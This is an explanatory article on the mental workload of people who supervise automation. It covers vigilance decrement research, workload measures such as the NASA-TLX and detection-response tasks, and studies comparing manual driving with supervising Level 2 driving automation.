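# The workload of monitoring automation, and how graceful degradation is meant to help the human supervisor

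## What does a person who supervises automation do, and how is mental workload measured?

A person who monitors automation watches a machine perform a task by itself and steps in when it fails. Pilots do this while the autopilot flies, operators do it in power stations and chemical plants, and drivers do it in cars that steer themselves. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have found that monitoring can be demanding even though the person touches nothing for long stretches, and that people often miss a failure or handle it badly. Graceful degradation is one of several remedies that engineers have proposed. A system with a fault gives up function in steps, while staying safe, instead of stopping at once, which should give the supervisor some time to understand the problem.

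### A job before and after automation

In the late 1960s, at paper mills without automatic control, the man who ran the papermaking machine, called the machineman, controlled the paper's weight by hand. Attwood (1969), in *The interaction between human and automatic control*, observed and interviewed machinemen at three such mills. Each time the machine filled a reel, a worker weighed five samples of the finished sheet and reported the weights. The machineman compared them with the weight ordered and, if they were off, turned the stuffgate, a valve that set the flow of pulp onto the machine. He knew from experience roughly how far to turn it, though machinemen gave rather different figures for the same change in weight.

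The job was hard because the weight responded slowly to the valve. After a turn of the valve, the weight typically stayed the same for about 3 minutes and then drifted towards its new value over 20 minutes or more. A machineman who took a sample early therefore saw only part of the change, and was tempted into a second correction that he later had to undo. In one night's record, the machineman moved the valve back and forth for six hours and ended at his first setting.

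Computer control takes most of this work away. In the discussion after his talk, Attwood described an installation where the computer was usually in control and the operator could make only very small changes if he had to switch back to standby. Another speaker, N. K. Bridge, had watched an operator at a different installation who used to move the valve as little as possible. After seeing the computer at work, the operator made more and larger changes on the few occasions when he controlled the machine himself. This is only one case, but it suggests that watching an automatic controller can change how a person controls by hand.

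David Strobhar, a human factors engineer, recalls in Chemical Processing's *Tasks to Activities* that chemical plant operators, too, once adjusted the process by hand, using valve handles that stuck out through the control-room wall. Automatic controllers replaced the handles, and operators now mostly monitor the control system and respond when something goes wrong.

### The two tasks that remain

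*Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), describes the work left to the operator of an automated system. The designer automates whatever he can and leaves the operator the rest, which may be an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody has thought much about supporting. The operator's two main tasks are to monitor whether the automatic system is working correctly and, if it is not, to call a more experienced colleague or take over himself. The time spent on each depends on the plant, since designers often automate normal running and shut-down but leave start-up and abnormal conditions to people.

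Bainbridge saw an irony in asking an operator to check that a control system is working well when the company installed it because it does the job better than he does. To notice that a process has gone wrong, the operator has to know what it should be doing at that moment, which takes special training or displays when the right values change over the course of a batch. Checking the computer's decisions is harder. If engineers can specify a decision completely, the computer makes it faster than a person could, using more variables and more exact criteria, so nobody can confirm in real time that it has kept to its rules. Bainbridge called the monitoring task impossible because the operator can only judge whether the decision looks acceptable, and if the company brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough for this decision, it is unclear what he should judge it by.

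This is an argument, not an experimental finding, and it applies more strongly to some systems than to others. Checking a result is often much easier than producing it. A machineman who cannot hold the weight of the paper steady by hand can still read a balance and see that the weight is wrong. Bainbridge's irony is most serious where a bad result appears too late to correct, or where only the machine can detect it.

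She also thought the job was bad for the person doing it, because it is "very boring but very responsible" and gives no chance to practise the skills that the responsibility requires. People cannot watch well for rare events for much more than half an hour, and an operator who takes over suddenly starts with a limited understanding of what the process is doing. She knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual.

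### What mental workload is

An operator who rarely touches the controls may still be thinking hard. Bainbridge (1974), in *Analysis of verbal protocols from a process control task*, studied how people share out electricity among five steel-making furnaces. The electricity board capped what the works could use in each half-hour, and each furnace needed very different amounts of power at different stages of its cycle. Experienced operators and students ran a simulation of this job while thinking aloud. They made only 9 or 10 control actions an hour. Between actions, an experienced operator mentally reviewed the furnaces, noted which stage each had reached, predicted when the next would change its demand, and chose his response in advance. Counting control actions would have missed almost all of this work. Once the review was complete, though, the operator chatted with the experimenter and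 only kept an eye on the power readings.

Mental workload, then, is the demand that a task makes on a person relative to the mental capacity the person has available for it. Researchers have not settled on a single wording. Longo, Wickens and colleagues (2022), in *Human Mental Workload*, collected more than 60 definitions and found none that everyone accepts, but most of them involve a task, a person and a limited stock of mental resources. Stapel, Mullakkal-Babu and Happee (2019), in *Automated driving reduces perceived workload, but monitoring causes higher cognitive load*, treat workload simply as a ratio:

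workload = demands of the task ÷ resources available to meet them

Workload, as the ratio of a task's demands to a person's capacity, rises when demand grows or capacity shrinks. Heavier traffic adds to the demand on a driver, while a bad night's sleep can raise workload even on an empty road because it reduces the driver's capacity. Practice lowers workload, so the same task can load a novice heavily and an expert hardly at all. Making a task smaller therefore does not guarantee a lower workload, particularly if capacity shrinks along with the task, as some theories of attention hold.

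Workload is therefore different from being busy. The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997), an American review of air traffic control, distinguishes the load that traffic imposes from the load that the controller experiences. When more aircraft arrive, controllers adapt by spending less time on each, dropping minor tasks, or keeping aircraft out of their sector. Visible activity is also a poor measure of workload, because keystrokes and radio calls don't show how hard a controller is thinking about a conflict between two flight paths. In a 1978 study that the Council reviews, Hurst and Rose had observers rate how busy controllers looked in 47 radar sectors around Boston and New York. The ratings rose with the peak number of aircraft but were unrelated to composite indices of how much control the traffic needed.

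The Council also cites a Canadian analysis of 217 air traffic control incidents, most of which happened in simple traffic. One explanation is that staying alert in light traffic takes more effort than it appears to. But the figures are counts, not rates, so the pattern may only reflect controllers spending more of their hours in light traffic.

Boredom and fatigue are also distinct from workload. A monitoring task can be boring because it offers little stimulation, yet still take up much of a person's capacity. Fatigue builds up over time. Controllers may feel steadily more tired over an eight-hour shift, but the Council found little evidence that they perform significantly worse by the end.

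Dispatchers who run electricity and gas networks sometimes have too little to do and sometimes too much. For *German version of subjective methods for measuring activation, mental workload, and attention*, Rey-Becerra, Tegtmeier and colleagues (2026) interviewed six dispatchers at a German energy company. In quiet periods, the dispatchers watch passively and their attention declines. When the network fails, they suddenly face several tasks at once and more information than they can easily absorb. They described the sudden change itself as especially exhausting. The researchers distinguish passive fatigue, caused by monotony and too little to do, from active fatigue, caused by too much to do.

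### How researchers measure it

The simplest way to estimate the ratio of demand to capacity, which nobody can observe directly, is to ask the person doing the task. The most common questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland developed at NASA's Ames Research Center in the 1980s. *Synthetic TLX* (2026) reports that nearly 10% of the papers at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction, used it in 2024. After finishing a task, people mark six scales: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (time pressure), performance, effort and frustration. The version for doctors in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), for example, asks how much thinking, deciding and remembering the task required, and how hard the person had to work to reach their level of performance. The performance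 scale runs from good to poor, so a high mark means more load on every scale. In the original procedure, people also judge how much each scale matters to the task, a step that the shorter Raw TLX omits.

The ratings have the advantage of coming from the person who did the work, but they reduce a long watch to a few marks made from memory, and two people may rate the same workload differently. The average can also mislead, a criticism that *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies* (2025) discusses. Suppose a dispatcher on a quiet night marks mental demand at 80, effort at 70 and frustration at 60, but physical demand at 5, time pressure at 10 and performance at 15. The average is 40. A clerk who marks 40 on every scale gets the same average, even though the two workloads are very different.

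Scoring how well people do the task, instead of relying on ratings, mostly fails for automation. When the car is steering, how well it keeps to the lane doesn't measure the driver's workload. Researchers therefore add a small side task and measure how much capacity is left over for it. In the detection-response task, a driver presses a button at each signal, such as a tone, and slower presses indicate that the main task leaves less attention free. The side task adds a little work of its own, and Longo and colleagues note that side tasks can disturb the main task and tend to detect only large changes in workload. A slow press may also come from either a fully occupied driver or one who is half asleep, so the experimenter needs other evidence, such as where the driver was looking, to tell which.

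Physiological signals can be recorded continuously and don't require an extra task. Mental effort tends to raise the heart rate, make the intervals between beats more regular and widen the pupils. But the heart also responds to movement, breathing and speech, while the pupil responds to light and stops tracking workload once a person is overloaded. Recordings of brain activity distinguish an easy version of a task from a hard one fairly well. Longo and colleagues judge them highly unsatisfactory when researchers apply a method from one task to another, as they would need to do to compare driving with watching a car drive.

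These measures can give conflicting results for the same people. Stapel and colleagues had 16 people drive a Tesla Model S on Dutch motorways, sometimes manually and sometimes supervising the automation. Tesla owners rated their workload lower with the automation on, and newcomers rated it about the same. But the detection-response task showed a higher load with the automation on, especially in complex traffic. The researchers conclude that drivers underestimate how much work attentive monitoring is.

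That may be right, but we should expect some disagreement even if both instruments work as intended. The questionnaire includes physical demand and frustration, which a car that steers itself might well reduce, while the button presses reflect only how fast a person can switch attention to the tone. Drivers also rate the whole drive after it ends, whereas their reaction times are recorded at each signal. A claim that automation "reduces workload" therefore means little without the name of the measure. Longo and colleagues recommend using ratings, performance and physiological signals together.

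### Situation awareness and the degree of automation

A person can work hard and still lack situation awareness, which is knowing what is happening in a system, what it means and what is likely to happen next. For the furnace controller, this might be knowing that one furnace is drawing heavy power, that the works will exceed its limit at this rate, and that the furnace will finish its present stage in ten minutes, so nothing needs to be cut back. Automation can reduce workload but also weaken situation awareness. The National Research Council gives the example of software that updates the times at which aircraft should reach each reporting point. The software spares controllers a routine task, but doing that task by hand also helped them remember the times. When the Council wrote, it was unclear how much this mattered in practice.

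The effect on the supervisor should depend on the degree of automation, which is the share of a task that the machine performs, from gathering information to deciding and acting. In the paper mill, a gauge that continuously reads the weight of the moving sheet automates only the gathering of information. A display that predicts the weight seven minutes ahead, which Attwood thought would help machinemen a great deal, also automates some of the interpretation. A mechanism that turns the valve by a preset amount automates the action but leaves the decision to the machineman. A computer that reads the gauge, picks the setting and moves the valve automates the whole task.

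The engineering body SAE International defines six levels of driving automation for cars, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (the car drives itself everywhere). Levels 2, 3 and 4 matter most for supervision. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road constantly and intervene when needed, with or without a warning. Stapel's drivers were supervising a Level 2 system. At Level 3, the car monitors the road under certain conditions, such as slow motorway traffic, and the driver may look away but must take over when the car signals. At Level 4, the car monitors the road and handles its own failures within the conditions it was designed for. If necessary, it must be able to reach a stable, low-risk state, such as a stop at the roadside, without help from the person inside. Engineers call this state a minimal risk condition.

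## Why does watching for rare events take effort?

During the Second World War, British airmen on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for the blips of German submarines. Although they were well trained and motivated, they missed more blips as a flight went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate, as Joel Warm recounts in *Vigilance and Target Detection* (1993). Mackworth's experiments began the laboratory study of vigilance, which is keeping attention on a source of information for a long time to notice rare events. Supervising a machine that seldom fails is much the same job.

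### Mackworth's clock

Mackworth replaced the radar screen with a plain white dial. A 6-inch pointer moved round it one step every second, but 12 times in 20 minutes it skipped a step, and the participant had to report each skip. About one movement in a hundred was a signal. Some people watched for an hour, some for two hours, and some for two half-hours separated by a half-hour break (Shalev, 2022, *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*).

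In Mackworth's experiment, accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half-hour and then more slowly for the rest of the two hours. A half-hour break restored performance fully. Later researchers found a similar decline in many other tasks and named it the vigilance decrement. At least half of the final loss usually occurs in the first 15 minutes.

Mackworth also gave some participants a telephone and told them to expect instructions. Only one message came, after an hour, and it encouraged them to try harder. Their detections rose sharply. Other participants had a second display showing an aircraft that would enter a danger zone after an hour, when they should expect more signals. This display made no difference to their detections. The telephone call both interrupted the watch and encouraged the watcher, so we can't tell which of the two helped. But the improvement is hard to explain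 if the watcher had simply run out of attention, because the call gave them no rest.

A fall in detections can have two causes. The watcher may have become worse at telling signals from non-signals, or more reluctant to report a doubtful one. Signal detection theory, a statistical account of such judgements, separates the two by also counting false alarms. It defines sensitivity, written d′, as

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

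where z converts a rate into standard deviations on the normal curve. Suppose a watcher starts by catching 80% of signals and raising a false alarm at 5% of non-signals, and ends by catching 65% with false alarms at 1.8%. Sensitivity is about 2.5 both times. The watcher can see the signals as well as before but has become more cautious, which is reasonable for someone who has learned that signals are rare. If false alarms had stayed at 5%, sensitivity would have dropped to about 2.0. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, point out that the detection rate alone, which most early researchers reported, mixes the two causes together.

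### The evidence that watching is hard work

In *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful*, Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews (2008) argued against the view, held by psychologists for decades, that boredom causes the decrement. On that view, a dull task gives the watcher too little stimulation, so arousal, the general wakefulness of the nervous system, sinks. The review draws on comparisons between tasks, workload ratings, blood flow in the brain, and measures of stress.

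*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) describes a 1979 experiment by Parasuraman that varied how much listeners had to remember and how fast the sounds came. People listened for three blocks of 15 minutes. Some had to notice a tone inside a burst of noise, so each sound contained everything they needed. Others had to notice a tone slightly louder than usual, so they had to remember the usual loudness. The sounds came either 15 or 30 times a minute. Detections fell in all four conditions, but sensitivity fell only for people who had to remember the usual loudness at the faster pace. We would expect this if memory and speed both use up some limited mental capacity.

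A later meta-analysis by See and colleagues (1995) combined 138 conditions from 42 studies and found that sensitivity usually fell during a watch, by 0.71 on average on a standardised scale. It fell by 0.72 in fast tasks that required people to remember a physical standard, such as a brightness, but by 0.91 in slow tasks with no such memory requirement, although only seven conditions were of this type. The meta-analysis therefore supports a real loss of sensitivity better than it supports Parasuraman's explanation of when the loss occurs.

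The ratings come mostly from the NASA-TLX questionnaire. In *Vigilance and Target Detection*, Warm reviews several experiments in which watchers rated their workload at the upper end of the scale, generally above the ratings for mental arithmetic, grammatical reasoning and memory search. Ratings rose when the signals were harder to see or when events came faster. *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness* (Grier, Warm and colleagues, 2003) reports an experiment in which 32 students watched a screen for 50 minutes and rated their workload near the top of the 100-point scale. Another 32 sorted playing cards by suit and rated theirs near the bottom. However, the card sorters worked for only four minutes, so the difference may partly reflect how long each group worked.

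Blood flow in the brain gives a measure of effort that doesn't depend on what people report. Active brain tissue produces more carbon dioxide, which widens the blood vessels and increases the flow. An ultrasound device on a headband can track the speed of blood in the main artery on each side of the brain. *Cerebral Hemodynamics and Vigilance Performance* (Warm, Matthews and Parasuraman, 2009) describes a 1998 study by Mayleben and colleagues, who used this method while people watched pairs of lines for 30 minutes. Some people looked for a pair in which one line was taller than the other, and some for a pair in which both were taller than usual. Blood flow fell along with detections, and was higher in the second task, where people had to remember the usual height. It stayed level in a comparison group who looked at the same lines with nothing to detect.

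Hitchcock and colleagues (2003) then tried to prevent the fall. Their participants watched a simulated air traffic display for 40 minutes, looking for aircraft on a collision course. In three groups, a recorded voice said "LOOK" to warn that a collision course was about to appear, and the warning was right 100%, 80% or 40% of the time. A fourth group had no cue. People with the perfect cue could ignore the display until they heard the voice. Their detection rate stayed stable, while the other groups' rates fell, most of all in the group without a cue. Blood flow in the brain followed the same order, but only on the right side and only when the aircraft were faint.

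Helton and colleagues (2007) also found a mismatch between blood flow and performance in a shorter task. During a demanding 12-minute watch, detections fell while blood flow and blood oxygen stayed level. Warm and his co-authors suggest that 12 minutes may be too short for a fall in flow to appear. If so, falling flow is not what causes the decrement in short tasks. In the longer tasks, comparison with a group that had no task shows that the fall in flow is not just an effect of time passing. It can't show whether the watchers had exhausted something or had stopped trying as hard, since either should reduce brain activity.

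The earliest evidence on stress came from measuring hormones. Frankenhaeuser and colleagues (1971) compared three hours of watching for brighter lights with three hours of using buttons, levers and pedals to respond to lights and sounds. They expected the watch to understimulate people, but adrenaline and noradrenaline rose during both tasks. Thackray and colleagues (1977) had people monitor a simulated radar display for an hour, looking for aircraft that left their assigned altitude. Afterwards, the participants felt more bored and tired than before, but also more strained and irritated.

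Later researchers used the Dundee Stress State Questionnaire, which measures engagement with the task (energy, motivation and concentration), distress and worry. After a monitoring session, people typically report less engagement and more distress. Matthews's *Task-Induced Fatigue, Operator Engagement and the Control of Attention* presents a study of more than 450 people who monitored a military display for an hour. Those who reported more engagement were better at distinguishing signals from non-signals, with modest correlations of between 0.22 and 0.39 across four versions of the task. Matthews allows that engagement might reflect available capacity, a brain system or a willingness to make an effort.

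### Four explanations of the decrement

Warm and his colleagues explain these results with resource theory, which holds that a person has a limited supply of attentional resources (the mental capacity a task draws on) and that continuous watching uses them faster than the person can restore them. If so, watchers should find the job effortful, harder tasks should produce a steeper decline, and rest should help. In reply to critics who had merged resource theory with research on willpower, Helton and Russell (2015) add that the watcher runs short of specific resources for controlling thought and action, not general willpower.

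Ian Robertson and colleagues proposed in 1997 that lapses in watching come from mindlessness. On this view, when a task is repetitive and signals are far apart, the brain's supervisory system stops keeping attention on the task, and the person responds by routine. Watching should then take little effort and leave people thinking about something else, and making the responses more routine should worsen performance. Robertson's group found that people who described themselves as absent-minded did worse on a routine task of this kind. However, Grubb and colleagues (1994) had found that absent-minded people did as well as others on an ordinary watch, but rated it as more mentally demanding. The absent-minded people seem to have compensated by working harder.

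The ergonomists Mark Young and Neville Stanton propose instead that attentional capacity shrinks when a task demands little. Someone watching on an easy job then has less attention available than they would on a moderately busy one, and may be unable to respond when demand suddenly rises. Adding some work to a very easy task should therefore improve performance. Their theory can also explain why an undemanding job feels like hard work, since workload can stay high if capacity falls along with demand. An older underload theory, which blamed low arousal alone, cannot explain this. The review *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* (2023) likewise criticizes arousal theories for not explaining the effort, tiredness and stress of watching.

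Other researchers think that watchers still have the capacity but gradually choose to use it for other things. Robert Kurzban and colleagues proposed an opportunity-cost model of this kind in 2013. In their model, a person who watches a dial gives up the chance to plan dinner or think about a friend, and the feeling of effort is the mind's estimate of that loss. As the watch goes on and yields little, the alternatives become relatively more attractive. People should therefore keep watching well if the task pays better or interests them more, and do worse if something attractive is at hand.

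The four accounts are hard to tell apart because most of them can explain the same decline in detections. *HD-tDCS mitigates the executive vigilance decrement only under high cognitive demands* (2024) explains that one way to test them is to change the demands of the task. If watchers exhaust their resources, the decline should be worse when the task demands more, but if they lapse because they have too little to do, it should be worse when the task demands less.

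### Grier's test of mindlessness

Grier and colleagues tested mindlessness directly. For 50 minutes, 64 students acted as inspectors in an electronics factory. Every three seconds, a picture of a part appeared for a fifth of a second. It showed a large green dot with a smaller dot on either side. In a good part, both small dots were 1 cm from the large one, and in a damaged part, one was 1.5 cm away. Ten of the 200 parts in each ten-minute period were damaged. The students practised first, and only those who caught at least 75% of the damaged parts continued. They handed in their watches and phones and did not know how long the session would last.

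Half of the students pressed a key when they saw a damaged part. The rest pressed it for every good part and did nothing for a damaged one. Robertson's group had devised this second arrangement to make responding routine. If routine makes people mindless, the students who pressed for good parts should have reported less workload, less stress and fewer thoughts about the task.

Half of each group completed the NASA-TLX, and the two groups' average workload ratings were almost identical. The others completed the stress questionnaire before and after the session. Both groups reported more thoughts about the task and how well they were doing after the session than before it. The score for these thoughts rose from 0.35 standard deviations below the norm to 0.48 above it among students who pressed for damaged parts, and from 0.05 below to 0.64 above among those who pressed for good parts. Both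 groups also finished more distressed and less engaged than the norm. Grier and colleagues concluded that detections fall because sustaining attention takes effort, and that the watchers had not stopped trying.

Detections fell in both groups too, but less among the students who pressed for good parts. These students also rejected 15.8% of the good parts by mistake, compared with 3.0% in the other group. Grier and colleagues attributed this to a conflict between pressing and holding back. The comparison is hard to interpret, though, because failing to press through inattention while a damaged part was on the screen counted as a detection for students who pressed for good parts but as a miss for the others. Their smaller decline in detections may therefore hide some inattention.

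The experiment is good evidence against the idea that watchers do the job without thinking or trying, but weaker evidence that they run out of resources. Only 16 students in each group rated their workload, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference between the groups. The engagement score, which includes concentration, was also low after the session, as we would expect if attention had drifted. A student who spends the last ten minutes worrying about mistakes is thinking about the task but may not be looking at the dots.

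### Later tests and replies

Experiments that vary demand have mostly favoured the resource account. *Vigilance decrement and mind-wandering in sustained attention tasks* (2023) used the task from Robertson's group, in which people respond to a stream of items but hold back for one of them. People correctly held back less often as the high-demand task went on, falling from 59% in the first block to 50% in the fourth, but stayed at about 66% when demands were low. *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* (2026) reviews other experiments that found steeper declines when people had to remember both locations and words than when they had to remember only one of the two.

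However, low demand does not always protect people, and some researchers question whether this task measures vigilance. Klein and Feltmate cite a 2024 paper by Bedi, Russell and Helton, who argue that the items are too easy to tell apart and that people make errors because they are too ready to respond. Someone pressing quickly and regularly may fail to stop in time even while paying attention.

The evidence on motivation is harder for a simple depletion theory to explain. *Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement*, a 2016 study, showed that the prospect of money can reduce the decline in performance. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, discuss studies by Drody and colleagues and by Schwartzman and colleagues, in which greater motivation and interest were associated with less mind wandering, less switching to other media and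 a smaller decline. If people had already used up their attention, it is unclear where the improvement came from. A resource theorist can reply that motivated people draw on a reserve or use what they have more carefully, but with enough such additions, the theory can fit almost any result. *Individual differences in brain attention networks* (2025) calls resource theory the leading account but notes that "resources" are hard to define and measure precisely.

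The resource-control theory of Thomson and colleagues is one attempt to reconcile the findings. It proposes that attentional resources stay constant rather than running out, but that the control directing them to the task weakens over time, so more of them go to unrelated thoughts. *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement* (2022) reports that people lose executive control, the ability to direct their own attention and actions, during the same session as their vigilance falls. This fits the theory, but fatigue or another common cause could also explain both declines.

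Researchers have also questioned whether watchers lose sensitivity. Thomson and colleagues asked people to pick out the names of four-legged animals from a long series of words. For one group, the series included other animals, which were easy to mistake for targets. Sensitivity appeared to fall in both groups when the researchers used all the responses. But when they compared only the targets with the similar animals, the fall disappeared, leaving only a growing reluctance to respond. In many vigilance tasks, people make almost no false alarms, so greater caution can only lower their hits. The calculated sensitivity, d′, then falls even though their actual sensitivity hasn't changed.

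Fraulini and colleagues replied that the argument had theoretical and methodological problems. Klein and Feltmate agree that it leaves out large parts of the literature, and think it goes too far in dismissing all loss of sensitivity. But other reanalyses point to lapses, periods when the person isn't attending at all. A 2026 study by McCarley and colleagues, cited by Lupiáñez and colleagues, found changes in caution, lapses and guessing over time, but no change in sensitivity. If lapses explain most of the decrement, that would be evidence that attention comes and goes rather than slowly draining away, although exhaustion might still make the lapses more frequent.

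### Frustration and the artificial task

Warm's review found that mental demand and frustration were the two main contributors to watchers' high NASA-TLX workload scores, so the scores don't only show that people dislike these experiments. They also don't depend only on how well people perform. Warm and colleagues (1991) found that brief whiffs of peppermint or muguet, a lily-of-the-valley scent, improved detection but did not reduce workload or stress.

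Workload ratings rise when signals are fainter or come faster, but this may partly reflect frustration, because fainter signals are also more frustrating. Cueing provides better evidence. Telling people when to look preserved both detections and blood flow, at least when signals were hard to see, which suggests that continuous looking takes effort in itself. Even so, it would be unwise to treat a high NASA-TLX score as a direct measure of used-up capacity.

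A more serious problem is that the task is artificial. The students in Grier's study sat alone in a dim, soundproof chamber, inspecting dots for course credit. Most process operators see far fewer events, can talk and move about, and have alarms to help them. Klein and Feltmate describe a long-standing tension between laboratory control and realism. They note that researchers who redesigned tasks to produce more false alarms made the tasks less like the jobs that prompted the research.

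People can also stay vigilant for longer than the standard experiments suggest. In the 1960s, Adams and colleagues had people monitor complex displays with 6 to 36 signal sources for several hours. Their performance hardly declined, although they missed a fair number of signals throughout. Fisk and Schneider (1981) found no decline once people had practised a detection for several hundred trials and could do it automatically. A skilled supervisor's performance may therefore decline less over time than a student's, but the supervisor may still miss signals from the start.

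Wartime radar crews brought the effect to Mackworth's attention, so it is not limited to students watching dots. Johnson and McMenemy (1989) had soldiers stand in a foxhole for three hours of simulated sentry duty and fire at pop-up targets. The soldiers became slower to detect the targets, and their mood changed from vigour to fatigue. In another study, people worked three consecutive 12-hour days, alternating four one-hour watches with data entry. They grew more drowsy and strained over each day and across the three days, especially when the watch relied on memory and the data entry was heavy. These settings were simulations, but they make it unlikely that the stress comes only from an unusual laboratory task.

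### Which explanations survive

Low arousal alone does not account for the effort and strain that watchers report, or for the rise in their stress hormones. The original mindlessness theory also fits the evidence poorly, because watchers report trying hard and thinking about how they are doing. Its central observation, that attention drifts away from monotonous tasks, remains part of mind-wandering research and the resource-control theory.

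Resource theory explains why performance usually declines faster in harder watches and why a reliable cue helps. It explains less well the effect of Mackworth's telephone call, the effects of reward and interest, and the steady blood flow in the 12-minute task. The opportunity-cost account explains the telephone call and the effects of reward and interest well, but it explains less well why a heavier memory load makes the decline steeper, unless the added effort makes the alternatives more tempting. Klein and Feltmate expect no single explanation to cover all the data, and Lupiáñez and colleagues take a similar view. The most plausible combination is that continuous watching takes effort, and that people become less willing or less able to sustain that effort when nothing happens.

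Young and Stanton's idea that capacity shrinks when demand is very low is harder to judge from this research. Most vigilance experiments ask people to make difficult discriminations at a steady pace, so they seldom create demand that low. Studying drivers whose cars steer themselves on an empty motorway would be a better test.

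## Is supervising automation more work than doing the task by hand?

The vigilance experiments show that watching takes effort, but they can't show whether it takes more effort than doing the task by hand, because Mackworth's clock task had no manual version. Cars make the comparison possible, because the same person can drive a stretch of motorway by hand and then supervise the car along it. Researchers have made this comparison many times. Some studies have found that supervising is less work than driving, some that it is more, and others that it is about the same.

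### Ratings in simulators and on the road

In 2014, de Winter and colleagues reviewed 32 studies in which people rated their workload at different levels of driving automation, mostly in simulators. According to Stapel and colleagues' summary of the review, workload was 21% lower on average with automation than in manual driving. But Vasta and Biondi (2025) point out in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* that much of the review concerned either driver aids such as cruise control or cars that hardly needed a driver. In the six conditions that matched Level 2, where the driver must watch the road throughout, the reduction was only 13.5%. Supervising the car therefore seems to offset part of the reduction in workload, although the two figures come from different people in different simulators.

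In *The effects of driving with different levels of unreliable automation* (2016), de Winter, Stanton and colleagues found that imperfect automation reduced mental and physical demand, but that people were more frustrated by automated speed control than by controlling the speed themselves.

Drivers on real roads have given less consistent ratings. Banks and Stanton (2016) had 32 people take a prototype car on a short but busy trip. The drivers rated their workload at 42 out of 100 with the automation on and 27 with it off. Stapel and colleagues note that these drivers had no earlier training with the system, reported problems with its behaviour, and answered interview questions on the way. The figures may therefore overstate the work of supervision itself.

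Kim, Revell and colleagues (2023), in *Partially automated driving has higher workload than manual driving*, also found higher workload ratings with automation, this time in three production cars on public roads. Ratings were higher in towns than on motorways, and higher among less experienced drivers. Only eight people took part, and the researchers advise caution. By contrast, professional drivers in a study by Heikoop and colleagues (2017) supervised a Tesla that followed another car along a motorway. They rated their workload at only 19 out of 100 on average, and the rating fell during the trip.

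These studies differ in the road, the car and the driver's experience, so we can't tell from the ratings alone which of these matters. The ratings also don't show whether the drivers were watching properly.

### Sixteen drivers on two roads

The Tesla experiment by Stapel and colleagues, in which ratings and reaction times gave conflicting results, varied both the traffic and the drivers' experience. Eight drivers owned or regularly used a Tesla with its automation, and the other eight had never used driving automation. Everyone drove two roads, once by hand and once with the automation on.

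One road was the Amsterdam ring, where traffic was dense and cars kept joining and leaving. The other was a straight motorway between Almere and Lelystad, where drivers usually ended up behind a lorry at about 85 km/h. Each of the four drives lasted about ten minutes. During five of those minutes, a tone sounded every three to five seconds, and the driver pressed a button strapped to one finger.

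The averages were as follows, with reaction times in milliseconds and workload on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Drivers and road | Reaction time, manual | Reaction time, automated | Rated workload, manual | Rated workload, automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners, busy road | 491 | 548 | 48 | 24 |
| Owners, quiet road | 386 | 379 | 32 | 10 |
| Newcomers, busy road | 460 | 532 | 43 | 43 |
| Newcomers, quiet road | 420 | 451 | 30 | 25 |

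Overall, drivers responded 38 milliseconds more slowly when supervising than when driving. The gap was 64 milliseconds on the busy road and 13 on the quiet one, though with so few drivers the difference between the roads could be due to chance. According to the international standard for this test, ordinary driving slows responses by about 52 milliseconds compared with not driving. Supervising in busy traffic therefore slowed responses by a similar amount beyond that. This was still modest compared with the difference between talking and silent drivers, which was about 240 milliseconds.

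The owners rated supervising about 23 points lower than driving, even though they responded more slowly on the busy road when supervising. They gave lower ratings on all six scales, including mental demand, so relief from physical work can't be the whole reason. Stapel and colleagues suggest that drivers misjudge one side of the workload ratio. They may underestimate how much monitoring demands or overestimate how much attention they are giving it.

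The researchers also mention that the owners, whom they recruited through a Tesla forum, may have rated everything favorably simply because they like their car. The newcomers trusted the automation less than the owners did (68 out of 100, compared with 85) and felt no relief. In simulators, though, newcomers report about as much relief as these owners did, perhaps because a mistake there can't hurt anyone.

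The sample was small and unusual. Reaction times were available for only 14 of the 16 drivers, all but one of the participants were men, and one of the experienced drivers was the study's own safety instructor, who had already watched eight other people take the test. The eye tracker kept crashing, so the researchers had no usable record of where the drivers were looking. Everyone drove with an instructor in the next seat and was repeatedly reminded to stay attentive, so the experiment measured the work of supervising a car as the manufacturer intends, for ten minutes at a time, and drivers alone on an ordinary trip may do much less.

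### What a slow response means

Vasta and Biondi report that in 2018 Biondi and colleagues also found poorer performance on a detection task during Level 2 driving, but interpreted it as a sign of lower workload.

Stapel and colleagues had good grounds for ruling out boredom in their own experiment. Their drivers felt no sleepier with the automation on, and their responses did not slow over time. Supervising also slowed their responses more on the busy road, where they were least likely to be bored. These results don't show what happens after an hour on an empty motorway.

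Recordings of brain activity might answer the question, since they don't depend on the driver's opinion or on pressing a button. In one method, the driver hears a series of identical sounds with an occasional different one, and researchers measure the brain's response to the different sound. A larger response suggests that the driver has more attention to spare. Vasta and Biondi list two such experiments. Figalová and colleagues (2024) tested 30 people on the road for at least two hours, and Solís-Marcos and colleagues (2017) tested 20 people in a simulator for about five minutes. In both, the brain's response was larger when people drove by hand than when they supervised the automation.

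The simulator drivers nevertheless rated manual driving as more mentally demanding. Like the Tesla owners, they felt less loaded when supervising but apparently had less attention available for anything else. Supervising may have used up their attention, or they may have become less attentive to everything, including the sounds.

Other brain recordings show no difference between manual and Level 2 driving. McDonnell and colleagues measured two brain rhythms that usually strengthen with workload or fatigue, first in 71 drivers on the road and later in another 30, and neither rhythm differed in either study. However, the 30 drivers in the later study pressed the button more slowly under Level 2. Either the slowing reflects a change in workload too small to show up in these rhythms, or it has little to do with workload.

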